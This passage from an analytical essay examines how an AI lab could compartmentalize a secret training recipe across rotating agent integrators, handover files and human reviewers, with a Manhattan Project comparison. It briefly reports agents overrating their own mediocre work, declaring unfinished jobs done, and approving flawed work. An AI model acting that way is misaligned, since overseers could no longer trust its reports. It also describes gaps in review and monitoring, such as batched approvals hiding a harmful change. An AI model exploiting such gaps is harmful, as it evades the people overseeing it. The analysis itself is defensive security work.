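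The practice is well established in banking. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) calls for at least two consecutive weeks away, because most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. An embezzler may have to answer a customer's question or adjust a record every few days. Under the guidance, the employee should have no physical or electronic access to the work during the absence, and another employee should process it. The absence should also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

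There is some evidence that this works. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, covers the 2026 study of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Median losses were 49% lower at organizations that used job rotation and mandatory vacations, and 55% lower at those that used management review. Organizations that require leave probably have other good controls too, so the leave may not explain the whole difference. The ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) also lists refusal to take vacations among the behavioural warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000.

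Rotation can expose an embezzler, who has to keep hiding the fraud, but it is less effective against a hijacked integrator, which needs to send out the recipe only once. Its successor might find the evidence the next morning, after the recipe has leaked. Rotation would be more useful against slow leaks, or against an integrator that keeps altering records to steer the research.

Giving a new integrator less information lowers exposure but also makes misuse harder to detect. A bank's replacement employee can notice a false entry because they have access to the same accounts, whereas an integrator that receives only labels, scores and needs has little to check. A laboratory that wants both secrecy and detection could assign the checking to a separate instance that reads the records of one merge and then ends.

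### Would a new agent notice?

Even with full records, a new agent might not notice that something is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether a new agent detects a hijacked predecessor, but there is evidence about detecting ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, mainly because developers could more easily make an evaluator sceptical than make an agent critical of its own work. At first, the separate agent found real problems but reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Developers had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before it judged reasonably well.

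Liu's text games, in which agents pass notes down a chain, give a more exact measure. When a note contained a false statement about the rules, the next note corrected it only 16% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% with GPT-6 Astra. It repeated the error 60% and 49% of the time, respectively, and otherwise left the subject out. False statements were rare, at 4% to 6% of the facts in later notes. But these errors were unintentional, and the next agent could test them directly in the game.

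A successor may also share its predecessor's blind spots if both run on the same weights, whereas a bank that rotates staff brings in a different person. The laboratory could use a different model for each successor, although it would then have to trust another supplier. It could also plant a few irregularities in old records and count how many of them new integrators report.

### What a new session needs

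Developers of long-running agents have had to solve the handover problem because a large task does not fit in one context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares the situation to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. When an agent ran out of context halfway through a feature, its successor had to guess what had happened and spent a long time repairing the application. Later in a project, a new instance sometimes saw that much of the work had been done and declared the job finished.

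In Anthropic's solution, the first agent sets up the project by creating a progress file, a version history and a list of required features, all marked as failing. For a copy of Claude's website, the list had over 200 entries. Every later agent reads the file and the history, makes some progress and records what it did.

The tests covered web applications, though Anthropic expected some of the lessons to apply to scientific research, according to VentureBeat. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes such a case. Over a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and came within 1% of an established program's results. Its progress file served as lab notes and could contain:

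- the current status and the completed tasks
- approaches that failed, and why
- tables of accuracy at important points
- known limitations

Mishra-Sharma considers it important to record failures, because later sessions would otherwise try the same dead ends. One sample entry notes that a numerical method did not work for the equations and lists its replacement. In the fictional laboratory, an entry like this would be a dependency note. A file that recorded the whole project this way would contain the recipe, the reasons behind it and a list of failures that a rival might also pay for.

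Mishra-Sharma also thinks this kind of tightly connected work may suit a single agent that works through it in order, starting subagents as needed. A small error early in the calculation can shift everything that follows, so finding it requires tracing the whole chain. A training method whose parts all affect one another presents the same difficulty.

Better models have weakened the performance argument for rotation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its perceived context limit, so Anthropic cleared the context and started fresh agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this behaviour was gone in Opus 4.5 and the resets had become "dead weight". A laboratory that rotates integrators today would do so mainly for security, and would have to accept any drawbacks of the handovers.

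### What shorter handovers cost

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured part of that disadvantage. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had other agents take over. Each successor received the unfinished code alone, with notes about the earlier work, or with the full record of that work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, then the median number of steps, counting both actions and tool responses.

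| What the successor receives | Median length of first prompt (characters) | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 7,200 | 46.4% / 99 | 42.5% / 49 | 34.3% / 175 |
| Code and free-form notes | 9,800 | 51.4% / 53 | 44.2% / 33 | 43.6% / 123 |
| Code and structured notes | 10,000 | 50.8% / 55 | 43.6% / 39 | 44.8% / 125 |
| Code and full record | 87,000 | 52.5% / 41 | 49.2% / 21 | 49.2% / 73 |

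Free-form notes added only about 2,600 characters but saved between half and four fifths as many steps as the full record. Their effect on the number of solved tasks was smaller, and statistically clear only for Devstral. Context mattered most when the earlier agent had already seen a test fail and tried to fix the problem. A successor with only the code could not tell what had failed or why the code had changed.

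These results are encouraging for short handover notes, but every successor could read the whole codebase. In a laboratory, the code may contain most of the recipe, so even the smallest handover in this test could expose the full recipe. To protect a secret, a reduced handover must also withhold the code, which would probably hinder successors much more.

Liu's games are closer to that situation, because the next player gets only the note. For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents passing 300-character notes did as well as one agent with a full memory did after about four attempts. The other two models did worse. Between 19% and 48% of what a model could learn from experience was lost.

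On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, its average score rose from 1.65 out of 5 with 300-character notes to 2.48 with 600 characters and 3.83 with 1,500, compared with 4.24 for an agent that remembered everything. Doubling the limit to 3,000 brought no further gain. However, 1,500 characters is about 375 tokens, and the cores of all five parts of a secret recipe could fit in 500, so a note long enough to avoid most of the loss could contain about three quarters of the core.

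Better instructions did not make up for a lack of length. Liu asked writers to revise the old note instead of starting again, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither made much difference. The timing of a handover probably matters more. Passing notes reduced the score by only 0.03 points in the 13 games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts, but by 1.01 points in the 23 that took it more than four attempts or that it never solved. A laboratory should therefore replace an integrator when it has settled a question, not at a fixed hour.

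The choice of successor matters too, even with a full record. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested this on difficult web searches with two GPT models, using a quality scale on which the stronger model scored 100 by itself. The score was 95.8 when the stronger model took over from the weaker one partway through, and 56.7 when the weaker model took over from the stronger. Rotating to a cheaper integrator to save money could therefore reduce quality more than the handover itself does.

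### The handover file as a target

A handover file can leak without anyone breaching an integrator. With full handovers, the file contains the whole recipe and stays in storage after the context of the integrator that wrote it is gone. If the integrators have a combined 1% risk of leaking the recipe, however many there are, and storage has a separate 1% risk, the total risk is about 2%. Replacing the integrators every hour would not reduce the half that comes from storage.

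Each reduced handover exposes less of the recipe, but a thief can combine them. In the design with three integrators, a thief who collects every note could use the lists of needs in them to reconstruct much of the dependency notes. A thief who can also open the sealed packages gets the whole recipe, although no integrator ever held more than 43% of it. The laboratory should therefore calculate exposure for the complete archive as well as for each instance and each file.

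Overwriting a file is not enough to erase its old contents. Lin describes how Cursor's agents regularly rewrote their working notes instead of adding to them, which kept the current version short. But both of Anthropic's accounts of progress files recommend a version history, which preserves overwritten text. Anthropic's Managed Agents service also stores a permanent log of every event, separate from the agent's context. If the software running an agent crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The log is a sensible safeguard against losing work, but it also retains the contents of a context after that context is cleared.

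Liu's remedy of showing the full record to whoever writes the next note also requires the laboratory to keep that record. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep a separate record for each merge and encrypt each one under a different key. The next integrator would receive a short note, and if a problem came up with a merge, a temporary instance could open the record for that merge alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include expiring data copies at ISL4, and the laboratory could likewise delete each record some time after its merge is settled.

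Anthropic warns that irreversibly discarding context can cause failures, because it is difficult to know which parts later work will need. If a deleted record held the only evidence that a schedule depended on a certain layer, the laboratory would have to rediscover that dependency by experiment.

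## Human-held integration

In a planning tree or a rotation, some agent still has to read about more than one part of the recipe. A laboratory could instead use human-held integration, in which agents work on individual parts and only people read across the parts and combine them.

Human-held integration is attractive because the researcher in the fictional laboratory receives the whole recipe at the end anyway. An orchestrator would be a second holder. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the recipe, the risk of a leak is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the researcher merges the results personally, the risk is 1%. But this assumes that one person can do the merging in time and without help from an AI.

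### Dividing, merging and approving

A laboratory that promises to keep people in charge of integration could mean any of three roles:

- dividing the work, which means deciding what the parts are and writing the briefs
- merging the results into a recipe
- approving what passes from one compartment to another

How much the agents learn depends on which of these roles people keep.

| Role that people keep | What agents still do | Most that one agent could hold |
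|---|---|---|
| Dividing only | One agent reads the 64 handovers and merges them | 100% |
| Merging only | One agent writes the briefs, using whatever people tell it about the results | Almost nothing at first, but up to 100% over time |
| Approving only | An orchestrator plans, and merges whatever gets through | Up to 100%, depending on what people let through |
| All three | Each worker carries out one part | 20%, plus whatever the briefs reveal |

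Having a person divide the work does little by itself to limit exposure, because the agent that merges the results still reads all of them. Human approval of handovers stops an architecture worker from receiving the new schedule. But the handovers are meant for the orchestrator, so approval does much less to limit what it sees unless the approver lets through only labels, scores and needs.

If people keep only the merging, the planner's exposure starts near zero but grows each time a person explains a result to it.

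Even when people keep all three roles, the briefs can reveal other parts of the recipe. Someone who has read everything will naturally want to explain an instruction. For example, they might tell a schedule worker to "use smaller adjustments, because the new architecture has no stabilizing layer." The worker could follow the instruction without the explanation, which reveals a detail of the architecture. But the explanation would probably improve the worker's experiments, so the person has a good reason to include it.

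When people do all the integration, peak exposure falls to 20% if only agents are counted, but one person knows the full recipe. A laboratory comparing designs should count people as well as agents. Otherwise, it could improve its figures just by moving the full recipe from an agent to a person.

### Who knew what in the Manhattan Project

The largest historical test of this design is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942. In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), Groves explains the need-to-know rule, under which each member was to understand his own part thoroughly and nothing more.

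The Nuclear Museum describes General Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. This is probably a slight exaggeration, since Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the work for the government, also knew a great deal. Groves divided the project among separate sites and controlled what passed between them. Nobody could travel from one site to another without permission. But the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, and the laboratory's senior scientists were the ones who combined the results into a weapon.

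Groves's superiors knew less about the project than he did. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, published by Manhattan Project Voices, Groves recalled not telling Secretary of War Henry Stimson that work on the barrier, a filter for enriching uranium, was going badly. Groves thought nobody in Stimson's position should have allowed such "freewheeling". In a separate 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that as far as he knew, Harry Truman had heard nothing of the project before becoming president. Keeping the overall picture to very few people protected the secret, but it left almost nobody who could have noticed a mistake by Groves.

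### Why Los Alamos was different

The need-to-know rule suited production because engineers had worked out the steps in advance, as in a fixed pipeline. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators of the uranium-separation machines kept the needles on their dials within a set range without knowing what the machines were for.

Los Alamos had to design something nobody had built before, and one group's results kept changing another group's problem. In 1944, measurements there showed that reactor-made plutonium would start its chain reaction too early in the planned gun-type bomb. The laboratory then reorganized around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and explosives experts became central to the project. Under strict compartmentalization, Oppenheimer could have passed on that one result, but not every exchange that followed from it. According to the Nuclear Museum, he insisted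 that weekly colloquia and other exchanges between scientists were essential. Groves tolerated open discussion inside a remote, guarded site.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on uranium enrichment in New York before coming to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944, so he brought knowledge from one compartment into another. At Los Alamos he worked on the theory of implosion. In June 1945, before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

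Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail, yet they "caught not one spy at Los Alamos", writes Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, in *Why spy?* (2015). He points out that for the first five years of the atomic age nobody would even have mentioned the spies. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, several months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one.

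David Greenglass, a machinist at the same laboratory, also spied for the Soviet Union. His sketches were far cruder than Fuchs's description, largely because a machinist needed to understand much less of the design. Access rules therefore limited what each spy could give away, even at Los Alamos. But the laboratory could not have kept Fuchs away from the bomb's design without losing his work on it.

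This suggests that a laboratory should keep the group that may discuss everything as small as it can. It does not show that the open discussion at Los Alamos was a mistake, because a strictly divided laboratory might not have finished the bomb in 1945.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Need-to-know protected Groves's secret partly because most workers could not guess the rest of the project. An Oak Ridge operator without physics training would have learned little from a dial. Groves worried more about experts. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), another excerpt from the memoir, lists his rules for keeping information out of print. One rule concerned publications that might reach readers who knew enough science to guess what was going on. Every worker agent has an expert's general knowledge, so a brief that would have been safe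 with the Oak Ridge operators may reveal much more to an agent.

In another respect, agents are easier to compartmentalize than people. Fuchs took what he had learned in New York with him to Los Alamos, but a laboratory can start a new agent instance with an empty context for every job.

The greatest difference is speed. In the Manhattan Project, people did both the detailed work and the integration, so those who merged the results only had to keep up with other people. Research agents can produce results far faster than anyone can read them.

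### How many people the reviewing takes

Suppose agents make r changes an hour and a person needs t minutes to review each one. The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

n = r × t / 60

If each change takes five minutes to review, keeping up with 1,000 changes an hour, roughly the peak rate in Cursor's browser project, requires about 83 people working at once. Agents also work at night and on weekends, so covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 hours requires about 350 reviewers.

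A staff of 350 would create a new exposure problem. Each reviewer would see 12 changes an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day. If software assigned the changes at random, every reviewer would soon have read about every part of the recipe. The laboratory could assign each reviewer to one part, but then none would notice when a change to the schedule conflicted with a change to the architecture.

Reviewing less makes the workload manageable. The table assumes that reviewers need 20 minutes for a batch of 50 changes and that 2% of changes cross from one compartment to another.

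| What people review | Reviewers needed at any moment | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 83 | Conflicts between changes that different people review |
| Batches of 50 | 7 | A harmful change that the rest of the batch outweighs |
| A random 5% of changes | 4 | Any problem in the other 95% |
| Only changes that cross compartments | 2 | Anything that happens inside a compartment |

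Batching leaves a reviewer 24 seconds for each change, so in practice the reviewer judges the batch by its overall result. Suppose a batch contains the new schedule, which lowers the score by 0.8 points with the old architecture, and 49 other changes that together add 2.0. The batch raises the score by 1.2 points, so the reviewer approves it. The model now includes a schedule that doesn't suit its architecture, and nobody has recorded the conflict in the dependency notes.

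If the goal is secrecy, reviewing only what crosses compartments seems the best use of reviewers' limited attention. This resembles the approvals in RAND's Dr. Chen scenario. But it covers only approval, and someone still has to do the merging.

A person who merges can read handovers instead of individual changes. If each of the 64 handovers takes 15 minutes to read and check, a round takes 16 hours of one person's time. The cost of that delay depends on the experiments:

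- If the workers need an hour for a round, they spend 16 of every 17 hours waiting. Making them ten times faster would shorten the cycle only from 17 hours to 16.1.
- If a round consists of large training runs that take a week, 16 hours of reading adds less than 10% to the cycle.

These figures count only reading time, so nights and weekends would lengthen the delays. Even then, human merging is practical for a few large experiments, but it is very slow for many small ones. A laboratory could let agents run quick experiments within each part and save human merges for decisions about large runs.

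### The pressure to hand the job back

Laboratories already have trouble giving agents' output enough human attention. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its October 2026 stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Over the three months to the end of September, average code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" this work instead of writing code line by line.

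If an engineer in 2024 needed 20 minutes to read the code one colleague produced in a day, reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Nobody can review code for 15 hours a day, so people must be reading more selectively, relying on automatic checks, or leaving some of the reading to AI.

The figures are a rough guide to the workload. As Montoro points out, the filing does not define a contribution or state what share of the generated code is used without human edits. More lines of code also don't necessarily mean more decisions to review. But the real increase could be much smaller than 45-fold and still leave far more than people can read closely.

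Slowing down would also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to describe each Claude model helping to build the next, and credits this process with advances that let it train and run models with less computing. Those advances are the kind of knowledge a recipe contains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that this loop is the core of the business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close it. A company in that position has a strong incentive to remove any step that has to wait for a person to read 64 handovers.

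### The assistant that reads everything

A laboratory may officially keep the human step while an AI does most of it. For example, the researcher might paste the best handovers into a chat window and ask which ones fit together. The researcher still decides and signs the final document, but the assistant has read every part and drafted the dependency notes. This makes the assistant another integrator with full-recipe exposure, so the laboratory is back to two holders and a risk of about 2%, and its research is slower.

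The most serious objection to human-held integration is that an AI tool can be exposed to the full recipe without anyone deciding to delegate integration to it. A text editor may have an assistant that reads whatever document is open, and a meeting service may transcribe and summarize the discussion. Since nobody designated these tools as integrators, the laboratory may not include them in its exposure count. They may also keep more copies than a well-guarded orchestrator would, or run on another company's servers.

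The laboratory could limit what each assistant can read instead of banning assistants. A ban would be simple, but people facing 64 handovers would be tempted to break it.

**Separate summarizers.** A separate instance could summarize the sixteen handovers for each part, so none of the four summarizers would hold more than 20% of the recipe. If each wrote 300 words, the researcher would read 1,200 words instead of about 48,000. Like a sub-planner, a summarizer might leave out an odd result that matters only to another part. It could copy unexplained observations word for word at the end of its summary, which would help if the list stayed short. The researcher could also ask follow-up questions, using a fresh instance for each so that no instance accumulates hints about other parts.

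Workers could report their results on fixed forms, with fields for a label, a score, what the result needs and what it removes from the old method. An ordinary program could then compare the forms. If a schedule form lists the stabilizing layer under needs and an architecture form lists it under removals, the program can flag the conflict without any language model reading both. This works only if both workers use the same term for the layer and the form has a field for the problem, so the program would miss interactions that nobody has thought of yet.

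Several people could each do part of the merging. With two people, one could take data and architecture and the other schedule and post-training. Each would hold 43% of the recipe, but between them they would cover only two of the six pairs of parts. Neither could examine the other four pairs alone, and those pairs account for two thirds of the dependency notes, or 13% of the recipe. The two could exchange forms about those pairs, or talk. Software can block messages between agents, but it cannot stop colleagues from discussing the problem, after which both may know far more than they were meant to.

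Technical controls could support all three measures. The researcher's computer could open each compartment in a separate session with its own assistant and block copying between sessions. The researcher would write the final document in an editor that has no assistant.

A researcher who is short of time and can't tell from the summaries and forms why a combination failed will want an AI instance to read the original handovers. If that instance reads only the two parts that failed to combine, the laboratory has in effect chosen separate merges, with a person deciding which parts to compare. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the laboratory should no longer claim that only people join the parts.

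### People and agents as keepers of secrets

Moving the recipe from an agent to a person helps only if the person is at least as good at keeping it secret.

| | Person | Agent instance |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before access | Background checks, references and a record of past conduct | Thousands of tests, including attempts to extract planted secrets |
| Deterrents | Dismissal, lawsuits and prison | None with an obvious effect |
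| Ways to obtain the secret | Bribery, ideology, careless talk or a job offer | Hostile text, stolen logins or copied logs |
| After the job | Remembers the main ideas but forgets many settings | Retains nothing if the laboratory erases the context and every copy |

Vetting can miss a spy and cast doubt on loyal people. British officials had cleared Fuchs, who had been a communist in Germany. When he handed the bomb project over to its civilian head, David Lilienthal, Groves sent a letter warning that some people the project had employed might not be loyal. On the blog Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein guesses that Groves had in mind people such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who was never shown to have spied.

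Some organizations have nevertheless relied more on vetting and less on compartments. According to the blog SIGINT Historian (2022), the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had far fewer internal compartments after the war than its predecessor at Bletchley Park. It started by vetting its staff and removed artificial barriers to sharing knowledge among them, while access from outside could remain strictly compartmented. A laboratory could similarly let a few vetted researchers talk openly while keeping its agents in strict compartments. It would gain the benefits of open discussion, as Los Alamos did, but a vetted researcher could still leak what they learned, as Klaus Fuchs did there.

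Unlike AI agents, people face legal liability for leaking secrets, which gives them a reason not to. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors announced four charges of trade secret theft against a Google engineer accused of secretly working for two technology companies based in China. But prosecution comes after the loss, and a foreign government may be able to protect a person who spies for it. The law also offers less protection when a researcher takes another job. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, and a former employer would struggle to prove that a good idea at a rival company came from the researcher's memory of their previous work.

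If a recipe's value lies in a few compact ideas, a human integrator may remember them indefinitely, and the laboratory can't delete that memory.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker. A case at OpenAI suggests that an attacker doesn't need the cooperation of the person who knows the secret.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that police arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer was not authorized to enter the room, but a camera OpenAI installed after the discovery recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The company said it had no indication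 that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, the room regularly hosted talks on proprietary research and product plans.

The case is not evidence that anyone stole a recipe. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, and the trial is due to begin in January 2027. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports that the defence argued prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence for their theory that he stole trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over.

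The recorder's location matters for human-held integration, whoever placed it. People who merge results talk to one another, and a microphone in their meeting room could capture several parts of a recipe together with the reasons they fit. That would be much like copying an orchestrator's context, but no server access rule would prevent it and no log would record it. A laboratory that moves integration from agents to people would have to protect its rooms, phones and calendars as carefully as its servers. The two highest levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Many researchers would probably refuse to work under such conditions, and a competitor with looser rules could hire them.
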